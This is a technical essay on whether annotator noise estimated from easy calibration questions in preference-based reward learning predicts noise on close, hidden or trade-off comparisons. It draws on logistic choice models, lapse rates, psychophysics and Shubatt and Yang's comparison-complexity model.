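# Whether annotator noise measured on easy questions predicts noise on hard comparisons

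## Comparisons, annotator noise and calibration questions

Reward learning means inferring a numerical measure of what a person wants from their answers or behaviour. Much of it relies on comparisons, which are questions that show two options and ask which is better. The options might be two chatbot replies to the same prompt, or two clips of a simulated robot trying to walk. The annotators who answer these questions make mistakes, and a system that learns from them has to allow for how often that happens. Designers commonly estimate this error rate by mixing in easy questions whose right answers they already know. But they usually want to know how far to trust an annotator on comparisons that are close, complicated or outside the annotator's experience, and the estimate helps with that only if errors on easy questions predict errors on these harder ones.

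Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks without showing the agents the true score. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network learned a reward from those answers, and the agent then trained to maximize that reward. Language model developers follow much the same two steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare replies because picking the better of two is much easier than writing an ideal one.

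### The logistic choice rule

Getting from picks to numbers takes a rule that links the value of the options to the chance of each answer. Write Δ for the gap, the difference in value between option A and option B, by the annotator's own standard or by a given reward. The usual rule is

P(A chosen) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The noise parameter β, also called the rationality coefficient, sets how steeply the chance of choosing the better option rises with the gap in value between the options. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of choosing the better option approaches 1. With two options this is called the Bradley-Terry model, and with any number of options it is called the Boltzmann distribution. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe one way to derive the model in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.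 They suppose that the annotator perceives each option's value with a random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logistic rule.

Chance of choosing the better option under the logistic rule:

| | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
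| β = 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Along each row the errors die away as the gap widens. People are not like that, or not quite: they misread, misclick and stop paying attention, and these lapses happen on obvious questions too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, whatever the gap. Half of the random answers come out right by luck, so the rule becomes

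P(A chosen) = 0.9 × σ(βΔ) + 0.05,

and the error rate never falls below 5%. For an annotator with β = 1 this addition raises the error rate at a gap of 4 from 1.8% to 6.6%. At a gap of 0.5 it goes from 38% to 39%, which hardly anyone would notice. So a constant error rate shows up almost entirely on the easy questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model low annotator effort in both ways. In one model, less effort lowers β, while in the other it raises the share of answers that are random guesses without changing the quality of the rest.

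### Choosing the next question

Human answers are expensive, so many systems use active learning, which means choosing questions instead of drawing them at random. The system keeps a running estimate of the reward and its uncertainty, and asks the question it expects to reduce that uncertainty most. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this to robotics, choosing each query to maximise the mutual information between the person's answer and the reward weights, which measures how much the answer should narrow down the weights on average.

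Such a system needs a value for β both to interpret answers and to decide how many to collect. Suppose it thinks A and B are equally likely to be better by 2, and the annotator picks A. The probability that A is better then rises to 73% if β = 0.5, or to 98% if β = 2. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that telling a gap of +δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so for small gaps halving β roughly quadruples the number needed.

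A system with the wrong β will also misjudge which questions are worth asking and whom to ask. Xing gives the amount of information that one answer carries about the gap as β² × q(1 − q), where q is the chance of the answer "A". At a gap of 0.5, an annotator with β = 2 supplies about thirteen times as much information as one with β = 0.5. At a gap of 4, the noisier annotator supplies about twenty times as much, because the better annotator's answer is almost certain in advance and so reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap.

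Selection methods generally avoid questions with near-certain answers, which contribute little, as Liu, Shi and Sun note. How strongly they avoid them depends on the method. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system which simply picks the questions with the most unpredictable answers ends up asking those that are hardest for people. Methods based on information gain are less prone to this, since a very noisy answer provides little information.

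### Reward scale and calibration questions

Only the product βΔ affects the answers, which is why the table above shows 88% at β = 0.5 with a gap of 4, at β = 1 with a gap of 2, and at β = 2 with a gap of 1. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether an annotator has strong preferences and high noise or mild preferences and low noise.

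*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward weights to add up to one. Under this convention, ordinary comparisons determine the weights and the noise separately if they are varied enough. Many systems instead set β to 1, so the learned reward absorbs the true value. Both conventions work only if a single β covers all the comparisons. If β can differ between comparisons, more answers to the same questions do not help. Xing shows that any set of rewards that puts the majority's pick ahead in every pair will then fit the data perfectly, given suitable values of β.

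β can be estimated if the gap is known from some other source. If an annotator picks the better option 88% of the time when the gap is 2, the log-odds of a right answer are about 2, and dividing by the gap gives a β of about 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) got their estimates this way in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by asking people to answer according to a reward function that the researchers had specified. In perceptual experiments, the experimenter sets the gap physically. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. At the smallest nonzero gap, a person with the lowest β would be right about 61% of the time, and a person with the highest about 94%. The gap between two options in a preference comparison can't be measured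 physically in this way.

Kaufmann and colleagues consider calibration against a known reward infeasible for most tasks. The more common substitute is a calibration question, or golden question, to which the designers know the right answer. The right answer gives the sign of the reward gap between the options but not its size. A batch of these questions therefore yields an error rate, but converting that rate into a β also requires specifying how large the gaps were.

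The choice of calibration questions also matters. Liu, Cai and colleagues want these questions to have near-certain answers, with good reason, because when careful people split evenly on a question, nobody can use it to tell a thoughtful annotator from a random one. Their procedure scores every candidate question with an existing reward model and keeps those on which the model is most confident. For most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on the most confident tenth of questions. They also want calibration questions to follow the same distribution as the rest of the work, so that annotators behave the same way on both. These two requirements conflict, because questions chosen for their certainty can match the others in format but not in difficulty. An active learner, meanwhile, selects questions whose answers it cannot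 predict.

### Three ways a comparison can be hard

Some comparisons are hard because the options are close in value. Two summaries of the same article may be equally accurate and almost equally clear, so the annotator has little basis for choosing. The logistic rule already represents this difficulty as a small Δ.

Other comparisons are difficult even though the options are far apart. Each option may be better on some attribute, as when one flat is cheaper but the other has more light and a shorter commute. Or the deciding difference may be hard to spot, as when a fluent reply is subtly misleading. Xing calls such cases "hard because hidden", as against "hard because close". The gap is large, but finding the evidence takes effort, so the answers still split nearly evenly. A system that assumes one β for all comparisons will treat that split as evidence that the two replies are about equally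 good.

Unfamiliarity depends on the annotator as much as on the question. A nurse may be very reliable when comparing two answers about drug doses but little better than chance on two answers about contract law that a lawyer could easily judge. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as a limitation of models that give each annotator a single β, since a person's reliability may vary widely across types of prompt. They point to newer models in which β varies with the type of context.

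The interface can help distinguish pairs that annotators judge equal from pairs they cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good or answer "unable to compare". They recorded equal pairs with the preference split half and half, and excluded the pairs that contractors could not compare. If the only options are A and B, annotators have to pick one in both cases, and the picks may look much the same.

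### What transfer would mean

An annotator will make more errors on close comparisons than on easy ones, even if β is the same for both. With β = 1, the rule predicts 2% errors at a gap of 4 and 38% at a gap of 0.5. A higher error rate on close comparisons is therefore not by itself evidence against an estimate from easy questions. Testing the estimate requires checking whether the same β fits both.

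The noise level transfers if the β fitted to an annotator's answers on easy comparisons also predicts how often that annotator errs on hard ones, given their gaps. Suppose the easy answers give β = 1 and the hard comparisons have a gap of 0.5. If the annotator gets 38% of the hard comparisons wrong, the noise level has transferred. If the annotator gets 45% wrong, the β that fits the hard answers is about 0.4, so the easy questions made the annotator look about two and a half times as steady as they are on the hard ones.

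Predicting noise on hard comparisons from easy questions requires different assumptions for different kinds of difficulty. If the options are merely close in value, the logistic curve must have the right shape, so that a slope measured at wide gaps still holds at narrow ones. If the comparison is difficult to make or unfamiliar, β must stay the same when the complexity or subject changes. This is a much stronger assumption, and the logistic rule gives no reason to believe it. Both assumptions are awkward to test because the gap on the hard comparisons must be known. If the gap is a guess, extra errors could mean a lower β or a smaller gap than assumed.

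The ranking of annotators can transfer even if the level of β does not. The ranking transfers if the annotators with higher β on easy comparisons also have higher β on hard ones, which must be true if each annotator's level transfers. Suppose two annotators have β = 2 and β = 1 on easy comparisons, and 0.8 and 0.4 on hard ones. Easy questions would correctly identify the better annotator but overstate both annotators' β on hard comparisons by a factor of 2.5. If the two annotators instead swapped values on hard comparisons, the average would stay the same, so a pooled estimate might look fine, but every decision about whom to trust would be backwards. The ranking is enough for a manager deciding whom to hire or pay a bonus, but a system that weights each answer by its annotator's β needs the level.

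Both definitions rest on the assumption that the scatter in the answers is noise. Suppose half the annotators have a firm preference for short replies and half for long ones. Each annotator may answer with perfect consistency, yet the pooled answers will split evenly, and fitting a model with one shared reward will give a β near zero. The usual calibration questions cannot reveal this, because designers choose them so that people with different tastes will agree.

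## What answers to easy questions reveal about noise

Suppose an annotator answers 50 easy calibration questions and gets 49 right. To predict from this how the annotator will do on close comparisons, a designer has to decide what caused the one error. It may be the kind of noise that β describes, which produces a few errors at wide gaps and many more at narrow ones. It may also be a lapse, and lapses are no more frequent on hard questions than on easy ones. The rule that Christiano and colleagues used, with its 10% of random answers, allows for both. For any rate of random answers λ it reads:

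P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × σ(βΔ).

Here λ is the lapse rate, the share of questions on which the annotator guesses without attending, and Δ is the size of the gap. Accuracy never exceeds 1 − λ/2, so an annotator who lapses on 4% of questions can be at most 98% accurate.

Researchers who simulate annotators often describe lapses as flipped answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences, gives its simulated annotators a β and, separately, a probability ε of reporting the opposite of their choice. Flipping a share ε of the answers lowers accuracy exactly as much as guessing on a share 2ε, so this is the same model in another notation. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robot-learning method, uses annotators who are perfect except that they flip 10% or 15% of their answers, equivalent to lapse rates of 20% and 30%. Other work, such as *Active Reward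 Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), which is about choosing which of several people to ask, omits lapses. It uses the plain logistic rule and assumes each person's β is known in advance.

### One score, several explanations

Suppose the annotator is right on 98% of questions with a gap of 4. If they never lapse, the log-odds of a right answer at that gap are ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. Dividing by 4 gives β = 0.97, which predicts 62% correct at a gap of 0.5.

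Now let the annotator have β = 3 and a lapse rate of 4%. At a gap of 4 they would almost never choose wrongly while paying attention, so the lapses alone hold them to 98%. At a gap of 0.5 they would get 80% right. The easy questions can't tell these two annotators apart, and several others would produce the same score:

| Lapse rate λ | β | Accuracy at Δ = 4 | Accuracy at Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
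| 0 | 0.97 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 98% | 64% |
| 0.03 | 1.32 | 98% | 65% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 98% | 72% |
| 0.04 | 3 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 98% | 91% |

Once λ reaches 0.04, lapses explain all the errors, and the score puts no upper limit on β.

The prediction that ignores lapses is the lowest in the table, and this holds for any easy score and any narrower gap. To see why, look at how far accuracy lies above the 50% that pure guessing would achieve:

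P(correct) − ½ = (1 − λ) × (σ(βΔ) − ½).

Lapses shrink this margin by the same factor at every gap, which *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes as compressing the curve vertically. The share of the margin that remains when the gap narrows therefore depends only on β, and it is larger when β is higher. If an annotator sometimes lapses, it takes a higher β to explain the same easy score. So a designer who ignores lapses will predict too low a score on hard questions, as long as β is the same on both kinds of question.

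If β falls as comparisons get harder, as some evidence suggests, the error goes the other way. An annotator whose β is 0.3 on the hard questions will get 54% of them right, with or without a lapse rate of 4%, so the prediction of 62% was too high.

The two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the annotator has a lapse rate of 4% and a β that drops from 3 on easy questions to 1 on hard ones. Their accuracy at a gap of 0.5 is then 62%, which is what the designer predicted by ignoring both the lapses and the drop. Correcting only for the lapses would have raised the prediction to 80% and made it much worse. A correct prediction at one gap is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

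### Lapses and slopes in psychophysics

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, faced this problem long before reward models existed. In a typical experiment, an observer has to detect a faint pattern, and the experimenter varies its strength from trial to trial. Plotting accuracy against strength gives an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. Stimulus strength corresponds to Δ and the curve's steepness to β.

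Researchers commonly fitted this curve with the lapse rate fixed at zero or a small constant. Treutwein and Strasburger note in *Fitting the psychometric function* that researchers often did not check whether these values were right, and that a wrong one can bias their estimates.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example of how much one lapse can distort a fitted slope. An observer has done 50 trials at each of five stimulus strengths and 49 at a sixth, the strongest, with no errors at the strongest. On the last trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. Accuracy at the top strength falls from 100% to 98%. If the fitted curve allows no lapses, that one error lowers its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the slope is 1.062.

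The cause is the fitting method, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. For an annotator with β = 3 and no lapses, the chance of an error at a gap of 4 is about 1 in 163,000. A single such error therefore leads the method to choose a shallower curve, even if that curve fits the rest of the data badly.

Adding hard questions to the data does not fully protect against this. Suppose the annotator with β = 3 and a lapse rate of 4% gets 98% of 50 questions right at a gap of 4, and 80% of another 50 right at a gap of 0.5. Fitting a single β without lapses to all 100 answers gives about 1.4, which predicts only 67% on the hard questions because the easy answers outweigh the direct evidence from the hard ones.

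Wichmann and Hill estimated the size of the bias in ordinary experiments by simulating observers who answered between 120 and 960 trials, with six stimulus strengths spaced in seven different ways. They set the lapse rate so that accuracy on the clearest stimuli levelled off between 95% and 100%. Fits that ignored lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst when the experiment included stimuli that observers should get right about 95% of the time or more, and most calibration questions are at least that easy.

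More data narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small constant instead of zero kept the estimates unbiased only if the true ceiling on accuracy was within about one percentage point of the assumed one. Wichmann had seen the fitted ceiling vary by five points even for a single observer, which is a reason to be wary of applying one assumed lapse rate to a whole pool of annotators.

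Wichmann and Hill recommended estimating the lapse rate along with the slope, within narrow limits, and reported that this left the estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. The vision researcher Prins disagrees in his 2012 article, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*. According to its abstract, he also found that assuming no lapses biases the estimates, but in his simulations estimating the lapse rate did not remove the bias. The remaining bias was largest when an adaptive method, psychophysics' version of active learning, chose the stimuli.

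*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, from the Palamedes Toolbox, simulates an observer who never lapses and answers 3,000 trials, all of moderate difficulty, with accuracy from about 62% to 85%. The best-fitting curve levels off at 93% instead of 100%. Curves with ceilings anywhere from 90% to 100% fit about equally well, each with its own slope, and they differ visibly only for stimuli stronger than any in the experiment. So moderate questions alone can't determine the lapse rate, much as easy questions alone can't determine β.

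Not every dataset shows lapses. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple grid world, then fitted several choice models to 1,812 answers. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, estimated from the data, did not improve any model's predictions, which surprised them.

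I would not read much into this result for unscreened annotators, because the study screened its participants. It recruited 143 people and excluded 58 who failed a test of whether they understood the task. It then excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a route on which the vehicle hit a sheep, a clearly bad outcome, because it took that choice as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. The remaining 50 had made no errors on the most obvious comparisons, where lapses are easiest to see.

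### How much one answer says about β

Easy questions are a poor guide to β even when nobody lapses, and it is possible to work out how poor. Let p = σ(βΔ) be the chance of a right answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to β is Δ(y − p). The variance of that derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation tells us about a parameter:

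I(β) = Δ² × p(1 − p).

With n answers at the same gap, the standard error of the estimated β is roughly 1/√(n × I). *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) gives the general version for logistic regression, which also weights each observation by p(1 − p).

As the gap Δ widens, the factor Δ² in this formula grows, because a given change in β moves the log-odds further. But p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes certain, and it eventually shrinks much faster than Δ² grows. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2) = 2, which holds at βΔ ≈ 2.4. A question is therefore most informative about β when the annotator gets it right about 92% of the time.

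Information about β from one answer, for an annotator with β = 1:

| Gap Δ | Accuracy without lapses | Information, no lapses | Information, λ = 0.04 and known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If annotators never lapse, a question at a gap of 8 carries about a twentieth as much information as the most informative question. With a lapse rate of 4%, it carries roughly a thousandth as much, even if the designer knows the lapse rate exactly, because almost any error at that gap will be a lapse.

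*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) shows that for logistic regression the best points to measure lie well inside the range, if the range is wide enough. For a straight line, the slope is best measured by taking half the observations at each extreme. When the position and slope of the logistic curve are both unknown, the best points are where the log-odds are plus and minus 1.54, or probabilities of about 82% and 18%. In a comparison, the position is already known because an annotator without a bias towards one side splits evenly when the gap is zero. Only the slope has to be estimated, so the best point moves out to a probability of 92%.

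The best gap depends on β, which is what the designer is trying to find. It is 4.8 for an annotator with β = 0.5, but only 0.8 for one with β = 3. Questions at a gap of 4 are close to ideal for the noisier annotator, but for the less noisy one they carry only about 0.2% as much information as the best questions. A fixed set of easy questions can therefore measure noisy annotators fairly well but provides very little information about less noisy ones.

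A designer also can't count on ordinary labeling to supply this missing information. Active learning selects questions whose answers are informative about the gap in value between the options, and answers are most informative about the gap when it is zero. Those answers carry no information about β, because annotators choose each option half the time whatever their β.

### What a perfect score proves

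If the annotator gets all 50 questions right at a gap of 4, the maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite, which predicts an implausible 100% accuracy on hard questions. A lower bound on the annotator's accuracy is more useful. Someone with 94.2% accuracy has a 5% chance of getting all 50 right, so 94.2% is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. This limit corresponds to β = 0.70, which predicts 59% accuracy at a gap of 0.5.

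Fifty right answers to fifty easy questions therefore show only that accuracy on hard questions is at least about 59%, and only if β is the same for both. This lower limit still holds if annotators sometimes lapse, because allowing for lapses only raises the predicted accuracy.

Asking more easy questions raises the limit very slowly. A hundred right answers out of a hundred raise it to 61%, and a thousand out of a thousand raise it to 67%. This is because the logistic rule makes the log-odds of a right answer proportional to the gap, so making the gap eight times as wide raises the odds to the eighth power. An annotator who is right 80% of the time at a gap of 0.5 has odds of 4 to 1 there, and so odds of 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, at a gap of 4. Showing with 95% confidence that an annotator is that good would take about 196,000 easy questions without an error, and no human could answer that many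 without a misclick.

Chance also has a large effect on the estimates that designers do get. The earlier annotator, with β = 3 and a lapse rate of 4%, has a true accuracy of 80% at a gap of 0.5. On 50 questions at a gap of 4, this person has a 36% chance of a perfect score and a 37% chance of making exactly one error. A designer who ignores lapses would predict 100% accuracy on hard questions after a perfect score, 62% after one error and 60% after two.

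### Easy questions as a measure of lapses

Very easy questions can measure the lapse rate. Palamedes Toolbox recommends including some "free trials", with a stimulus so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse. These trials carry almost no direct information about the slope, but they help estimate it by ruling out some combinations of slope and lapse rate that would otherwise fit the harder trials equally well. Shen and Richards likewise work out separate best stimulus strengths for estimating the curve's position, slope and lapse rate.

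How easy a question must be to identify lapses depends on the annotator. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only errors that would persist however strong the stimulus became, and warns that errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. Ordinary errors fall below one in a thousand at a gap of 7 for an annotator with sensitivity β = 1, but only at a gap of 14 for one with β = 0.5. If a designer uses questions with a gap of 4 and treats every error as a lapse, an annotator with β = 0.5 and no lapses will appear to guess on about 24% of them.

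Lapses are rare, and half of them produce no error because the guess is right. *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out that nobody can tell from the data alone which errors came from inattention. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants answered 16 very easy "catch trials", and most made no errors. A single error among 16 implies a lapse rate of 12.5%, so the estimate can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. For an annotator who lapses on 4% of questions, 50 easy questions give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points, as large as the lapse rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 1.3 points takes about 500 questions.

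Even an exact lapse rate would be little help in predicting noise on hard questions, where lapses barely change accuracy. At a gap of 0.5, a lapse rate of 4% lowers the accuracy of an annotator with β = 3 by about one percentage point, while a fall in β from 3 to 1 lowers it by about 19.

### The unknown size of the gap

These calculations assume a gap of 4 on the easy questions, but the designer seldom knows the gap. The 98% score determines only the product βΔ, which is 3.9. If the easy gap is 4, then β = 0.97 and the prediction for a comparison with a gap of 0.5 is 62%. If the easy gap is 2, then β = 1.95 and the prediction rises to 73%. If it is 8, then β = 0.49 and the prediction falls to 56%.

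The designer does not need the gaps in any particular unit, since without lapses the prediction depends only on their ratio:

log-odds on the hard question = log-odds on the easy question × (Δ hard / Δ easy).

But knowing the right answer is not enough to calculate this ratio. Many calibration questions include a dominated option, one that is no better than the other on any attribute and worse on at least one. If two flats are identical except for the rent, the cheaper one is the right answer whether the difference is £5 or £500 a month, so the answer key is the same in both cases.

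Designers could estimate the size of the gap with an existing reward model, but the model's scale depends on the annotators whose answers trained it. If the model has no separate β, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), the difference between two scores estimates βΔ for that original pool of annotators. A difference of 4 means that the pool preferred the better option by odds of about 55 to 1. Dividing a new annotator's log-odds by the score difference shows how steady they are relative to the pool, which may be enough for comparing people. But lapses in the pool distort the scale, most of all at the wide gaps used for calibration questions. If the pool lapses on 4% of questions, its odds of choosing the better option will never be much above 49 to 1, however wide the gap.

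Even if the ratio is correct, the shape of the curve is still an assumption. Suppose again that accuracy is 98% at a gap of 4, with no lapses and constant noise. The logistic rule predicts 62% accuracy at a gap of 0.5. If the annotator's errors in judging value follow a normal distribution instead, the prediction is close, at 60%. But if they follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar in the middle but produces very large errors far more often, the prediction is 85%. Questions at a single wide gap cannot show which form is right, because all three curves pass through 98% there. Knox and colleagues call it an "undesirable crutch" for a learning algorithm to depend on noise having one very specific form.

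## How the difficulty of a trade-off changes noise

So far, each annotator has had a single β. A more general rule lets β vary with the comparison:

P(A chosen) = σ(β(x)Δ),

where x stands for the features of the pair, such as how many attributes the options differ on. Statisticians call noise of this kind heteroscedastic. Two pairs with the same gap can then have different error rates, and a β measured on one type of pair need not hold for another.

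Xing showed that if β(x) can take any value for any pair, the rule fits almost any set of answers. So a model of this kind is useful only if it specifies in advance which features raise or lower β.

### Similarity at a fixed gap

Similarity between two options may reduce noise by making the errors in judging them more correlated. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a comparison as two uncertain impressions of value, one per option, whose errors can be correlated. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). With independent errors this is 1.41, and an annotator comparing options whose values differ by 0.5 is right 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.45, and the annotator is right 87% of the time.

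People's errors in judging similar options are plausibly correlated because the options share features. Someone who misjudges the value of a garden will make the same error for two flats that both have one, so the error cancels when they compare the flats. Similarity should therefore reduce noise when the difference in value stays the same, but similar options are often also close in value, which makes them harder to tell apart. Tversky and Russo studied the role of similarity in binary choices in 1969.

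A model with a single β cannot represent this effect, because it reduces each option to one number and uses only the difference between them. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) note in their review of research on similarity and choice that experiments soon showed the limits of such "common currency" theories.

### The ratio of the gap to the summed differences

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which they last revised in September 2025, give an exact formula for how trade-offs affect accuracy. They assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. The person choosing does not know the two values but receives a noisy signal about which is higher. The signal is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, plus a normally distributed error with variance 1/τ. The person picks whichever option the signal favours, so

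P(correct) = Φ(√τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity τ measures how easy the comparison is. At τ = 0 the person guesses, at τ = 1 they are right 84% of the time, and at τ = 4 they are right 98% of the time.

The size of the gap affects accuracy only through τ, which rises with the ratio

r = |Δ| / (sum of the weighted attribute differences, ignoring their signs).

Two pairs can have the same gap of 0.5 but different values of r. If the options differ on only one attribute, and A is better by 0.5, the absolute differences also add up to 0.5, so r = 1. If A is better by 3 on one attribute and worse by 2.5 on another, the absolute differences add up to 5.5, so r is about 0.09. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 whenever one option dominates the other, because no differences cancel out.

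Shubatt and Yang also give an example with three equally weighted attributes. Option A scores (10, 7, 9) and option B scores (3, 15, 5), so A is better by 3 in total, but the absolute differences add up to 19 and r = 0.16. If A is changed to (3, 14, 9), its total stays the same, but it ties with B on the first attribute and trails by only 1 on the second. The absolute differences now add up to 5, and r rises to 0.6. The model predicts fewer errors because the person choosing has less to add up.

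To turn the ratio into an error rate, they fit a curve with two parameters:

P(correct) − ½ = (½ − κ) × (1 − (1 − r)^γ).

Here κ is the error rate when one option dominates, and γ sets how quickly accuracy improves as the ratio rises from zero. Like λ/2 in the lapse model, κ caps accuracy on even the most obvious question.

In the phone-plan experiment, the best fit was κ = 0.09 and γ = 2.36. With these values, people would get the single-attribute pair right 91% of the time and the trade-off pair right 58% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by the gap of 0.5 gives a β of 4.6 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. This is a sevenfold difference, whereas a single β would predict the same accuracy for both pairs. The size of the difference is uncertain, because a straight line through the same experiment's error rates gives 94% and 70%, which makes the difference in β about threefold.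 The two fits disagree at low ratios partly because only the curve has to reach 50% when the gap is zero.

### What a dominated option can measure

The annotator in the earlier example is right on 98% of questions with a gap of 4, which implies β = 0.97 if there are no lapses. If these questions each had a dominated option, the same score would imply κ = 0.02 in Shubatt and Yang's model but would not determine γ. The table compares the two models' predictions, using the γ values that Shubatt and Yang fitted to phone plans (2.36) and lotteries (0.71).

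| Attribute differences | Gap | Ratio r | Accuracy, β = 0.97 | Accuracy, γ = 2.36 | Accuracy, γ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% |
| +10, −6 | 4 | 0.25 | 98% | 74% | 59% |
| +3, −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 62% | 60% | 53% |

The models make very different predictions for two of these pairs. For the pair with a wide gap and a large trade-off, the single-β model predicts almost no errors, while the ratio model predicts errors on 26% to 41% of answers. For the pair that differs by 0.5 on one attribute, the single-β model predicts errors on 38% of answers and the ratio model on 2%. Their predictions for the close trade-off are similar.

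If Shubatt and Yang are right, questions with a dominated option are a very poor way to measure noise on trade-offs. An annotator's answers to them can be used to estimate κ but not γ, no matter how many there are. At least the designer no longer needs to know the size of the gap on these questions, because it doesn't affect accuracy.

In a model with correlated errors, noise on easy comparisons does limit noise on hard ones. Shubatt and Yang discuss three options that score (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on two attributes. The first two dominate the third, but choosing between them requires a trade-off. In this model, the standard deviation of the error in that trade-off can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations in the two easy comparisons. If an annotator is right 98% of the time on each easy comparison, they must be right at least 75% of the time on the trade-off. The ratio model sets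 no minimum above 50%. Shubatt and Yang consider this an advantage of the ratio model, since people can be certain that each of two options beats a third and have no idea which of the two is better.

They also prove what a person's choices must look like for the formula to hold. With three or more attributes that all matter, choice probabilities fit it if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

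- Small changes in the options never make the probabilities jump (continuity).
- Shrinking all the attribute differences in the same proportion changes nothing (linearity).
- If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as reliably as the weaker of those two results (moderate transitivity).
- No comparison is easier than one with a dominated option (dominance).
- Merging differences from two attributes into one, as in the example above, never makes a comparison harder (simplification).

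Any choices that satisfy these conditions also determine the curve and the relative attribute weights. This avoids the problem Xing raised, because β(x) can no longer vary freely from pair to pair.

Linearity is the hardest condition to accept because it implies that people spot a penny's difference in rent between otherwise identical flats as reliably as a £500 difference. Shubatt and Yang intend the model for attributes on which people can easily rank the options. That assumption may be reasonable for prices but not for the clarity of two explanations, because an annotator can also misjudge which one is clearer.

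An earlier model by He and Natenzon allows for this kind of mistake by dividing the gap by the straight-line distance between the options instead of the summed differences. But it can predict more errors when one option dominates the other than when the choice involves a trade-off. For example, (4, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 3) are both better by 4 than an option that scores zero on everything, and only the first has no drawbacks. Their straight-line distances from that option are 4 and 3.7, so the model predicts more errors on the first. Shubatt and Yang's ratios are 1 and 0.67, so their model predicts fewer errors on the first, as expected. They suggest that He and Natenzon's model suits cases where people find single attributes hard to judge, or disagree about whether an attribute is good or bad.

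### Tests on phone plans, delayed payments and lotteries

Shubatt and Yang ran two new experiments on an online survey platform. In the first, participants chose phone plans for a hypothetical customer whose data usage they knew. The plans had two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a charge per gigabyte, and participants could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. The cheaper plan was therefore the right answer regardless of participants' own tastes. In the second, participants chose between payments of $1 to $40 at dates up to two years away. Each participant made 50 choices, including ten repeated questions, for a total of more than 66,000 choices across the two experiments. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used existing data with over a million choices.

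| | Problems | Variation in error rates explained by r | Variation in inconsistency explained by r | Inconsistency at r = 0 and r = 1 (fitted line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 662 | 32% | 3% | 26% and 7% |
| Delayed payments | 1,097 | 59% | 2% | 27% and 7% |
| Lotteries | 10,920 | 45% | 10% | 28% and 18% |

Inconsistency here means giving a different answer when the same question is repeated. The ratio explains only 2% and 3% of it in the two regressions, but these figures understate how much the ratio matters. The regressions appear to treat each repeated question as a single observation, either changed or unchanged, and no model can predict individual slips well. The fitted lines are more informative. For phone plans and payments, they show people changing their answers almost four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest.

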